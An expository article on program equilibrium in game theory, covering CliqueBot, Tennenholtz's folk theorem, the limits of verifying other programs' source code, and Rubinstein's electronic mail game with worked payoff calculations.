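# Program equilibrium when agents cannot fully verify each other's source code

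## What program equilibrium is and what it takes for granted

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its player. Two self-interested players can cooperate stably in such a game even if they meet only once and the usual theory predicts that neither will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the field open-source game theory. They count human institutions among the possible players, because one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code.

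All of this depends on what a program can learn by reading the other's source code. It may receive no code, or code that isn't what the other agent runs, or it may see all of the code and be unable to work out what it does. Cooperation might then decline gradually as doubt increases, or it might fail completely at the first small doubt. Complete failure is a real possibility. In the electronic mail game, a coordination problem devised by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, players still fail to coordinate when they have any finite number of levels of "I know that you know that I know", but not the full infinite chain.

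### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, sets among programmers. Two of them each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping her own space closed while the other's is open. Opening the space is cooperation and keeping it closed is defection. With Row's payoff first in each cell, the numbers are:

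| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

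Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defection is also the cautious choice, since with these payoffs it guarantees at least 0, while cooperation can result in a payoff of −1. He regards dominance as the most powerful of the arguments. Its strength is that it applies whatever a player believes about the opponent.

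It does, however, compare Row's two actions with Column's action fixed. In a program game she cannot always count on that.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

A program game starts from an ordinary game, the base game, and changes what the players choose. Row picks a program $p_1$ and Column a program $p_2$, each from a set that the rules permit. Row's program takes the text of Column's as its input and outputs an action, $p_1(p_2)$. Column's program outputs $p_2(p_1)$. Player $i$ then receives the base-game payoff for that pair of actions, which Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes as

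$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big).$$

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. For Row, this means that for every permitted alternative $p_1'$,

$$u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big) \;\geq\; u_1\big(p_1'(p_2),\, p_2(p_1')\big).$$

The alternative $p_1'$ appears twice on the right-hand side because changing Row's program may change her own action and also changes the text that Column's program reads, which may change Column's action. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, explains this in terms of functions, saying that a player who chooses a machine chooses a response to the opponent's entire description, while a player in the base game chooses only an action.

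Suppose Column has submitted a program that cooperates with one particular text and defects against every other, and that the program with that text cooperates in return. (CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is the best-known program of this kind.) Row can submit that text and get 2. If she submits a program that always defects, Column's program defects too, and she gets 0. Switching to defection, which raised her payoff by 1 in the base game, now lowers it by 2. Defecting is still better than cooperating against any given action of Column's, but Row can no longer switch to it without changing his action.

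Cooperation is still not inevitable. If Column's program always defects, Row's best response is a program that always defects, and vice versa. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Any Nash equilibrium of the base game in definite actions survives in the program game as a set of programs that ignore their input. Reading code only adds to these equilibria. No program does best against every opponent. Unconditional defection earns 3 against a program that always cooperates, but 0 against the selective program above.

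The definition also needs a rule for programs that never produce an action. Howard observes that if each program tries to work out what the other will do before responding, each calculation depends on the other and neither finishes. Rubinstein points out a related defect in the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates." When both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, so it doesn't determine an action. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by permitting only programs without loops, which always stop. Howard sets a time limit, and Rubinstein gives each player a default action that applies whenever the machine fails to produce one.

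The choice of rule can matter. Rubinstein's example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. They get 2 and 1 if both choose $a$, 1 and 2 if both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ. If both defaults are $b$, some machine gives a best response to every machine it could play against, but no such machine exists if the defaults differ.

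### Where the idea came from

Howard began with a 1966 argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who held that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion. Row should therefore cooperate, because Column will make the same choice as she does, and she gets 2 if both cooperate but 0 if both defect. Howard called the argument unusual, and he avoided the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation by replacing the people with programs. He borrowed the economist Ken Binmore's picture of players who wear their own complete descriptions, coded as numbers, on their foreheads. Howard then printed a short BASIC program that could recognise its own text, and showed that such a program can sustain cooperation in a single play.

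As his paper was going to press, Howard discovered that R. Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Rubinstein presented the construction again in section 10.4 of his 1998 book, as the "Turing Machine Game" (a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer). Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" in 2004, along with a formal programming language and a folk theorem. The theorem states that every payoff is the payoff of some program equilibrium if the players can reach it by independent play and it gives each player at least as much as the others cannot prevent that player from getting. He traced the underlying idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program equilibrium*, by van der Hoek,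 Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), credits Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with its formal development. Oesterheld begins the history with McAfee.

Howard replaced the players and also changed what they are assumed to know. Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational, that they know each other to be rational, that they know that they know this, and so on. Howard dropped all of these assumptions and assumed only that the players know each other's algorithms. Whether this one assumption can replace the others depends on what the others were needed for.

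### Common knowledge, and why coordination seems to need it

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To make this exact, write $K_i(A)$ for the set of circumstances in which person $i$ knows the fact $A$. For two people, let

$$K^1(A) = K_1(A)\cap K_2(A), \qquad K^m(A) = K^1\big(K^{m-1}(A)\big).$$

$K^1(A)$ is the event that both agents know $A$, and $K^2(A)$ is the event that both know that both know $A$. The event $A$ is common knowledge when $K^m(A)$ holds for every $m$.

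The higher levels can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with diners at a barbecue who cannot see their own faces. If exactly two of them have sauce on their faces, each of the two sees the other and so already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. At the second ring both wipe their faces. The announcement made this reasoning possible because each learned from it that the other also knew somebody was messy.

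Coordination appears to require confidence at every level at once. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a couple lose each other in a department store. Robert should look on the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go there only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs confidence about her confidence, she needs confidence about his confidence in hers, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. Common knowledge that both will go to the second floor would be enough, because it covers every level, but the example leaves open whether something weaker would also be enough.

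In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a single public event can support an infinite tower of knowledge, even among people with finite minds. Everyone must know that the event occurred, and anyone who knows this must know that everyone else knows it. The fact in question must follow from the event, and people must know that they draw the same conclusions. An announcement made aloud in a room meets these conditions. An exchange of source code seems able to meet them too, but only if Row can tell, from holding Column's true text, that Column's side holds hers.

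A second difficulty is that players may need to coordinate on which program to submit. Suppose Row and Column each choose between two programs, X and Y, each of which cooperates only with copies of itself. The players get 2 each if they submit the same program and 0 each if they submit different ones. If Row thinks that Column will submit X with probability $p$, then X is worth $2p$ to her and Y is worth $2(1-p)$, so she prefers X when $p$ is above one half. Column reasons in the same way about her. The dilemma has become a coordination problem, like the one in the department store example. Reading code cannot help the players choose, because only their programs read it, after the players have submitted them.

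Under Howard's assumption, the submitted programs don't need beliefs about beliefs, because each can read the other's text. The players still need some shared expectation about which programs to write, and the setup still assumes that everyone knows the rules of the exchange and knows that everyone else knows them. Duclaux and colleagues make this explicit by stipulating that the set of permitted programs is common knowledge.

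### Facts and conduct

A player can be unsure which game she is playing, what the payoffs are, or whether the other side has received a message. She can also know all the facts and still be unsure what the other player will do. Rubinstein illustrates the difference with the Battle of the Sexes, where both players know every payoff, but player 1 cannot choose sensibly without knowing how player 2 thinks. If player 2 always goes for his own highest payoff, he will choose $b$, and player 1 should too. If he does that only against opponents he considers weak, the right choice depends on what player 1 believes he thinks of her.

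Players can learn from a program's source code how it will respond to a given opponent, but not whether the payoffs are what everyone supposed. This limits any comparison with the electronic mail game, where the uncertainty begins with the payoffs.

Reading source code assumes a lot, even as a way to predict an opponent's behavior. Rubinstein calls the assumption that a player knows the opponent's algorithm "very strong". In ordinary equilibrium theory, a player knows how others behave, probably from observing a stable pattern, but a program game requires her to know the opponent's program itself, including how it would respond to programs it has never faced.

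### Four assumptions

The standard model assumes that the text a program reads is complete and correct. In Tennenholtz's programming language, the symbols P1 and P2 stand for the submitted files, so a comparison between them is always accurate. Duclaux and colleagues replace this with a transparency map, a rule that determines what information one program receives about the other, from nothing to its exact identity. If the map reveals nothing, each player is in effect choosing an action in the base game, and the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Games in which players observe each other's commitments with error also weaken the assumption of complete and correct text.

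The model also assumes that the displayed text is the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's setting, one shared computer holds the files and executes them. He remarks that this computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select, and assumes that those actions happen. If Row could display one program and run another, the dominance argument for defection would apply again. Column's program reacts to the displayed text, so Row could change what she runs without changing Column's action, and defecting would earn her 1 more whatever Column's program does. The assumption that the displayed code is what runs is weaker when a machine has to prove to a distant party which code it has loaded.

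The reader must also be able to work out what the text implies. A program that only compares two files needs almost none of this ability, whereas one that responds to the opponent's behaviour needs a great deal. Even in principle, no machine can predict, for every opponent, whether that opponent will ever stop when it reads the machine's own description. Rubinstein gives the standard proof, which builds an opponent that computes the machine's prediction about it and then does the opposite. The practical limits are tighter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opposing program that is something like a large neural network. Programs with a limited search for proofs, players too simple to count the rounds of a long game, and programs that run their opponents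 instead of reasoning about them all weaken this assumption.

Finally, each player fixes a program before any program is read and cannot replace it afterwards. Suppose Row submits a cooperative program, waits until Column's program has read it and committed to cooperating, and then substitutes one that defects. Row gets 3 and Column gets −1, even though Column's program read the complete text of the program that would have run at that moment and analyzed it correctly. The assumption is weaker for systems that their owners can update or replace after an inspection.

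## Cooperating only with an exact copy

A program can respond to another program's code without understanding any of it, if all it does is compare two files. CliqueBot works this way:

```
CliqueBot(other program):
    if the other program's text is identical to my own text
        cooperate
    otherwise
        defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) chose the name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because the program cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

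Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because they cooperate with each other and get 2 each, while CliqueBot defects against a player who submits any other text, leaving that player with at most 0. Tennenholtz proves the same for every Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual defection always gives each player a lower payoff than mutual cooperation.

CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back.

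### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot needs access to its own text, but it can't contain a copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz's language solves this with a keyword, MY PROGRAM, which stands for the file in which it appears. Oesterheld gives each program its own source code as an input, but notes that the same results hold without that input if the programs can reproduce their own source, as quines do.

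A quine has two parts. The first part stores the text of the second part as a string. The second part rebuilds the whole program by writing that string twice, once in quotation marks (which reproduces the first part) and once without them (which reproduces the second). The string never has to contain itself, so there is no infinite regress. CliqueBot can rebuild its own text this way and compare it with the opponent's file.

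The trick works for any task because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computable functions. The theorem guarantees that for any program that does something with a text supplied to it, another program does the same thing with its own source code. Barasz and colleagues use the corresponding result for arithmetic, the diagonal lemma, to write CliqueBot as a logical formula.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

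The same comparison can enforce much more than mutual cooperation. In a game with $n$ players, let

$$v_i=\min_{s_{-i}}\;\max_{s_i}\;u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$$

be the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player $i$ when she makes the best reply to their strategies $s_{-i}$. The strategies may be random, but the players randomise independently. In this notation, Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers all payoffs $(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ that independent strategies can produce and that satisfy $w_i\ge v_i$ for every player. No other payoffs arise in a program equilibrium.

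In his construction, all the players submit the same file. It lists the strategy each player should use if everyone complies and, for each player $i$, the strategies the others use to hold $i$ to $v_i$. When the file runs for player $j$, it compares each other player's file with its own, in order. At the first mismatch, it plays $j$'s part in punishing whoever submitted the different file. If all the files match, it plays $j$'s agreed strategy. If only player $i$ deviates, she therefore gets at most $v_i$, no more than she would get by complying.

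The construction handles only deviations by a single player, which is all that a Nash equilibrium requires. If players 1 and 2 both deviate, the remaining players punish only player 1, because their programs check player 1 first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the reference payoffs, $v_i$ is 0 for both players, so the threat is to defect. That threat can also support unequal agreements. If the shared file makes Row always cooperate and Column cooperate half the time, Row gets 0.5 on average and Column gets 2.5. Row would prefer the equal agreement, but if she submits anything else while Column submits this file, she gets at most 0. The theorem shows which agreements the players can enforce, but not which one they will choose.

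### Lawyers, advertisements and other commitment devices

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) generalises from programs to commitment devices. A device can be anything that acts for a player in a way that depends on the other player's device, such as a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. The only formal requirement is that every pair of devices determines a pair of actions. Two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's violate this requirement, because no two prices fit both advertisements. The paper avoids this circularity by making each device respond to the other device rather than to that device's action. CliqueBot follows the same rule, so it always reaches a decision.

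In one of their examples, divorcing spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. All lawyers know each other's type. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, and hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, whatever the other spouse does.

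The same isn't true of CliqueBot. Against a program that cooperates only with some other text, submitting CliqueBot earns 0 and submitting that text earns 2. Flexible lawyers avoid this problem because they recognise a type that many different lawyers can share. This only works if someone can reliably tell which lawyers are flexible, and the example assumes that everyone in the profession can.

Devices can also reach payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs cannot. Consider a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. Both get 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Ideally the players would toss a coin to decide who fights, for an average of 5 each. If they randomise independently, their highest equal payoff is an average of $3\tfrac18$ each, which they get by relinquishing with probability 3/8. Kalai and colleagues report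 the same two figures for a variant of this game.

Their devices replace the coin with a lottery that the players control jointly. Each player submits a plan and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to choose the outcome. As long as one number is uniformly random, so is the result, and the other player can't bias it. If the plans differ, each device plays a punishing strategy. The devices compare only the plans, so players can cooperate even if their random numbers differ.

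Each player may also decline to commit and play the original game. Even so, any payoffs that the players could reach with a shared coin are equilibrium payoffs if they give each player $i$ at least $v_i$. The theorem assumes that the players have no private information about the game. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* relaxes this assumption by adding devices that reveal such information conditionally.

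### One added comment

Suppose Row submits CliqueBot and Column submits the same program with an added comment, which the computer ignores. The texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get 0. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses this example and adds that a C++ version and a Python version would also defect against each other. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces were enough to stop two programs from matching.

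Neither player is exploited, but each gets 2 less than if both had cooperated. The mismatched pair isn't an equilibrium, because Row could copy Column's text and raise both payoffs to 2. But if Column copies Row's text at the same time, the players have swapped programs and both still defect.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They doubt that the parties would choose the same contract without communicating, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even without binding commitments. CliqueBot is therefore much less fragile when players can agree on a file in advance. Its weakness matters most between strangers, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version.

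A program could delete comments and spaces before comparing source code, which would remove the most trivial mismatches but wouldn't help with two programs that do the same job by different steps. It could also carry a list of approved texts, but it couldn't assess a program that isn't on the list. Barasz and colleagues consider such a list and call it a patch, because someone outside the program must first work out which texts will cooperate in return.

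### Equal behaviour instead of equal text

A more ambitious fix is to compare what the programs do. Van der Hoek and colleagues treat a program as a function of two texts, its own and its opponent's. Adding a comment to a program doesn't change this function, so a program that tested for equal functions would cooperate with a commented copy of itself. The program's own text has to be an input because CliqueBot and its commented copy each cooperate with a different text, and would otherwise count as different functions.

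No program can carry out this test correctly on every pair of programs. Let $A$ be a program that always cooperates, let $M$ be any computation, and let $B$ be a program that runs $M$, ignores the result, and then cooperates. If $M$ stops, $B$ behaves exactly like $A$. If $M$ never stops, $B$ never reaches the instruction to cooperate. (If the rules impose a default action on programs that never stop, let $A$ and $B$ use the other action.) A correct test for equal behaviour would therefore determine, for every $M$, whether $M$ stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

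Rice's theorem extends the argument to almost any question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. "Cooperates with me" is such a property when the rules permit arbitrary programs.

Rice's theorem rules out a test for program equivalence that is always right and always gives an answer. A program can still use a cautious test that recognises many equivalent programs, and defect when the test can't decide. It can also check an easier property instead. Cooper and colleagues' programs, for example, check only whether the other program accessed its private random numbers, because Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether the output depends on them.

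Van der Hoek and colleagues instead restrict the programs to small decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other player does. They analyse these strategies by model checking, an automatic way to verify that a finite system has some property. Two such strategies can cooperate without having the same text. But "I cooperate if you do" becomes circular again, and Barasz and colleagues object that in many interesting cases several outcomes satisfy all the conditions, or none does. Later programs search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, or run the opponent's code to check.

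### When the page arrives blank

CliqueBot also depends on always receiving the other program's text. Kalai and colleagues leave open what devices can achieve when the players can't fully observe them. The following illustrative example and its arithmetic don't come from the literature.

Suppose that each program, independently and with probability $q$, receives a blank page instead of the other's code. The players know $q$ but can't influence it. CliqueBot now needs an instruction for blank pages, and the simplest is to defect. In the reference game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Each of two copies cooperates with probability $1-q$, so each player expects

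$$3(1-q)-(1-q)=2(1-q).$$

CliqueBot defects against a player who submits any other text, whether or not her page arrives, so she gets at most 0. The equilibrium therefore holds for every $q$, although the payoff shrinks as failures become more common. CliqueBot can now be exploited, because with probability $q(1-q)$ it reads its own text and cooperates while its copy receives a blank page and defects. With $q=0.1$, this happens to each player 9% of the time.

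Alternatively, the program could cooperate when the page is blank. Two copies then always cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits a defecting program earns 3 when her text fails to arrive and 0 otherwise, so she averages $3q$. The equilibrium holds if $3q\le 2$, so $q$ can be as high as 2/3.

When $q$ is above 2/3, the program can cooperate with probability $b$ when it sees a blank page. Copies then earn $2(1-q+qb)$ and a defector earns $3qb$. The highest $b$ that keeps defection unprofitable is $2(1-q)/q$, which gives copies $6(1-q)$.

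| Chance of a blank page | Copies that defect on blank | Copies that cooperate on blank | Defector facing a program that cooperates on blank | Copies with the best value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 (not an equilibrium) | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Cooperating on a blank page works only if the players cannot cause one. If Row could hide her program's text, she would do so and defect, and Column's program would cooperate, giving her a payoff of 3 every time. Defecting on a blank page protects Column from this, but neither reply protects him from a page that displays false code.

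A small chance of failure does little damage with either reply. If Row's program recognises its own text, it cooperates, even though Column's program may have received a blank page and be about to defect. Row's program doesn't have to estimate what Column's program received or concluded, because the players wrote the reply to each case into the file before anything was sent.

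## The electronic mail game, played by people and by visible programs

In the blank-page example, both players knew the payoffs, and only the code could be missing. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, considered players who may fail to learn which game they are playing. His example closely resembles the coordinated attack problem in computer science, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who sometimes get lost.

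Two players each choose A or B. The world is in state a with probability $1-p$ and in state b with probability $p$, where $p < 1/2$. Each player gets $M$ if both choose the action that matches the state, and nothing if both choose the other action. If they choose differently, the player who chose B loses $L$, where $L > M$, and the other gets nothing.

| Player 1's action, player 2's action | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
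|---|---|---|
| A, A | $M$, $M$ | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, $-L$ | 0, $-L$ |
| B, A | $-L$, 0 | $-L$, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | $M$, $M$ |

Only player 1 learns the state. In state a the computers send nothing. In state b her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

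Suppose $M=1$, $L=2$, $p=0.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. On average, nine messages arrive in state b. If messages never got lost, the players could choose A in state a and B in state b and get 1 each. Rubinstein showed that with any loss rate $\varepsilon$ above zero, they always choose A, however many messages arrive. They then get 1 in state a and nothing in state b, an average of 0.60. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, about a million messages arrive on average in state b, but the players still get 0.60.

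### Why neither player ever chooses B

The proof starts from the smallest number of messages and works upwards. In state a, player 1 chooses A, because B never pays her more there and costs her $L$ if player 2 chooses A. (If player 2 were certain to choose B she would get 0 from either action, so there is also an equilibrium in which both always choose B. The proof sets it aside by assuming that she chooses A in state a.)

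If player 2 has received no message, either the state is a, which has weight $1-p$, or the state is b and the first message was lost, which has weight $p\varepsilon$. State a is more likely because $p$ is below one half, and player 1 chooses A in that state. Player 2 therefore chooses A, which gives him a positive expected payoff, while B would give him a negative one even if player 1 always chose B in state b.

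Next, suppose player 1 knows that the state is b but has received no reply to her first message. Either that message got lost, or it arrived and the reply got lost. The probability that her own message got lost is

$$z=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is always above one half. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.526. If her message got lost, player 2 has received nothing and chooses A, as the previous step showed. Choosing B is therefore worth at most $(1-z)M-zL$, which is negative because $L$ exceeds $M$. Choosing A is worth 0. She chooses A.

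The same reasoning applies to player 2 when he has received one message and heard nothing since. His reply probably got lost, in which case player 1 is in the position just described and chooses A, so he chooses A too. Every further message leads to the same calculation with the same $z$, because the player waiting for a confirmation always thinks it more likely that the last message she sent got lost than that the confirmation did. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through a case in which each player gets 2 for matching and a player who chooses B alone loses 4. At every stage after player 1 has learned that the state is b, her expected payoff is below −1 from B and 0 from A.

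The induction applies only to players who can follow it as far as the number on their screen, so people who reason only a few steps ahead might still choose B after a long exchange.

### Common p-belief

The approximation to common knowledge that matters for equilibrium is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), even though many confirmations also look like a good approximation. Since $p$ already stands for the chance of state b, let $r$ be the required level of belief. An event $E$ is common $r$-belief if both players assign it probability at least $r$, both assign probability at least $r$ to the event that they both do so, and so on without end.

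We can check whether $E$ is common $r$-belief without going through infinitely many levels by finding an event $F$ such that, whenever $F$ occurs, both players assign probability at least $r$ to $F$ and at least $r$ to $E$. Then $E$ is common $r$-belief whenever $F$ occurs. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, states that the two definitions are equivalent and credits Monderer and Samet with the result.

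The e-mail exchange fails this test for every $r$ of one half or more. Suppose the computers have sent exactly $n$ messages between them, so that the $n$th got lost. The player who should have received it thinks it more likely that only $n-1$ were ever sent. Both players can therefore be confident that at least $n$ messages were sent only if at least $n+1$ were. They need another message to be confident of each other's confidence, and one more for each further level, so a finite exchange supports only finitely many levels.

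In the worked example, state b becomes common $r$-belief once the first message arrives, but only for $r$ up to $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, or 0.474, and later messages never raise this limit. To risk B in state b, a player must assign probability at least $L/(L+M)$, or 2/3, to the other choosing B. Morris proves a link between this kind of threshold and common belief for a closely related family of games. If $q$ is the confidence at which a player is indifferent between the two actions, reasoning like Rubinstein's eliminates the risky action unless the player assigns probability at least $q$ to the favourable conditions being common $q$-belief.

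Giving players more information can reduce their common belief in an event. In one of Morris's examples, two players have no information about an event that has a probability of, say, 0.99, and the event is common 0.99-belief. In another, they receive information with the same structure as the e-mail exchange, and the event isn't even common ½-belief.

The automatic confirmations cause the same problem in Rubinstein's game, though the calculation here is not from these papers. Suppose player 1's computer sends one message and player 2's computer never replies. In state b, player 1 is 90% sure that the message arrived. If player 2 chooses B whenever he receives it, her expected payoff from B is $0.9\times1-0.1\times2=0.7$, compared with 0 from A. Player 2 also does best by choosing B when the message arrives, because he then knows the state and her action. Coordination on B is therefore an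 equilibrium even without visible code. Adding confirmations destroys this equilibrium because player 1 can see when no reply has come, and her confidence that the message arrived then falls from 90% to 47.4%.

Common p-belief is also stricter than iterated p-belief, with which Morris contrasts it. In iterated p-belief, player 1 is confident of the event, confident that player 2 is confident of it, confident that player 2 is confident that player 1 is, and so on, and likewise for player 2. The two are equivalent when the players are certain but can differ when they are only confident, because a player can be confident of each of two facts without being equally confident that both are true.

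His example has six equally likely states. Player 1 can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 5 from 6. Player 2 knows only whether the state is one of 1, 3 and 4 or one of 2, 5 and 6. The event is that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the threshold for confidence is 0.6. In state 3 all the separate chains hold, but the joint chain breaks at the third level. Both players are confident of the event only in states 1 and 3, and both are confident of this shared confidence only in state 3. Player 2 never assigns state 3 a probability above 1/3, which is below the threshold.

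Iterated belief matters when players adjust by experience. Suppose two players play Morris's version of the e-mail game many times, occasionally switching to the best response to what the other has been doing. They start by choosing B at almost every message count. At each revision, one player stops choosing B at the lowest counts where that player still chose it. B therefore disappears gradually, although players never choose it in any equilibrium of the kind Rubinstein considers.

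Equilibrium coordination can survive small doubts if they take a different form. According to *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), players with finitely many actions who can coordinate under common knowledge of the game can almost coordinate under common p-belief for some $p$ close enough to 1. This fails with a continuum of actions. In the paper's example, everyone wants to choose an action close to everyone else's, and some conventions are better for society than others. There is an equilibrium under common knowledge in which the players always adopt the best convention, but under common p-belief, however close $p$ is to 1, they choose the same action regardless of which convention would be best.

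### Generals who follow orders

Morris and Shin also show how much of the e-mail result depends on incentives. In their version of coordinated attack, the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. A simple plan is for him to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and for the second general to attack if he has received at least one message. If the first message gets lost, the first general attacks alone. When any message may get lost, no plan that sometimes produces a joint attack can rule out a lone one. But if the loss rate is low enough, the simple plan gives the generals a higher expected payoff than any other, and they nearly always attack together when the enemy is unprepared.

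The plan works if the generals follow orders. If they act in their own interest, the first general won't want to attack if no confirmation comes. The second general, expecting this, won't want to attack after only one message, and the induction begins again. Morris and Shin conclude that good coordination is easier among processors that carry out a protocol than among people with their own goals.

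A program game combines the two situations, because self-interested players write the programs and the programs then carry out their instructions. The simple plan survives only if no player would want to submit a different program.

### The same game with visible programs

Suppose the players submit programs before anyone learns the state, and each program reads the other's text completely and correctly. Only the e-mail is unreliable. This version of the game and its arithmetic don't come from the literature. Both players submit the same file:

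```
Shared file:
    if the other player's file differs from this one
        play A
    otherwise, when running for player 1
        play B in state b and A in state a
    otherwise, when running for player 2
        play B if at least one message has arrived, and A if not
```

Player 1's part of the file takes no notice of confirmations. In state a both programs play A and the players get $M$ each. In state b they get $M$ each if the first message arrives. If it gets lost, player 1 has chosen B alone and loses $L$, while player 2 gets 0. Their expected payoffs are

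$$U_1=(1-p)M+p\big[(1-\varepsilon)M-\varepsilon L\big],\qquad U_2=(1-p)M+p(1-\varepsilon)M.$$

With the numbers above, $U_1=0.6+0.4(0.9-0.2)=0.88$ and $U_2=0.6+0.36=0.96$.

If either player submits any other text, the opposing program always plays A. The best reply is then always to play A as well, which is worth $(1-p)M$, or 0.60. Player 2 never gains by doing this. Player 1 doesn't gain either as long as

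$$(1-\varepsilon)M\;\ge\;\varepsilon L.$$

In the example, this holds for loss rates up to 1/3. The same condition makes coordination possible with a single message and no confirmations. Visible code lets player 1 commit to ignoring information that would otherwise give her a reason to change her mind.

| Chance that a message gets lost | Player 1, visible programs | Player 2, visible programs | Each player in Rubinstein's game |
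|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (best equilibrium) |
| 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Without visible code, the payoff drops from 1 to 0.60 as soon as there is any chance of losing a message. With visible code, payoffs fall in proportion to the loss rate until this file stops being an equilibrium at a rate of 1/3. Other files can be equilibria at higher loss rates. At 0.35, for example, the players could use a shared coin to choose between this rule and one in which player 1 plays B only after a confirmation. That would give them about 0.67 and 0.72, both above 0.60.

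Two programs that always play A are also an equilibrium, because the base game's equilibria survive here too.

### A switch that player 2 cannot see

Suppose the players try to follow the same plan without showing any code. In state b, player 1 receives no confirmation with probability 0.19. When that happens, her expected payoff from B is $0.474\times1-0.526\times2=-0.58$, so she would rather play A. Player 2 can't detect this change, because his computer sends and receives the same messages either way.

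By switching, player 1 avoids a loss of 2 in the 10% of state-b cases where her first message got lost, but misses a gain of 1 in the 9% where the message arrived and the reply got lost. Her payoff in state b rises by $0.20-0.09=0.11$, and her overall payoff rises by 0.044, from 0.88 to 0.924.

But once player 2 expects this, he no longer wants to play B after receiving only one message, because player 1 has probably received no confirmation and will play A. Player 1 then requires more confirmations before playing B, and player 2 does the same, until neither ever plays B. The induction starts from a gain of 0.044 that player 1 can get without player 2 seeing it.

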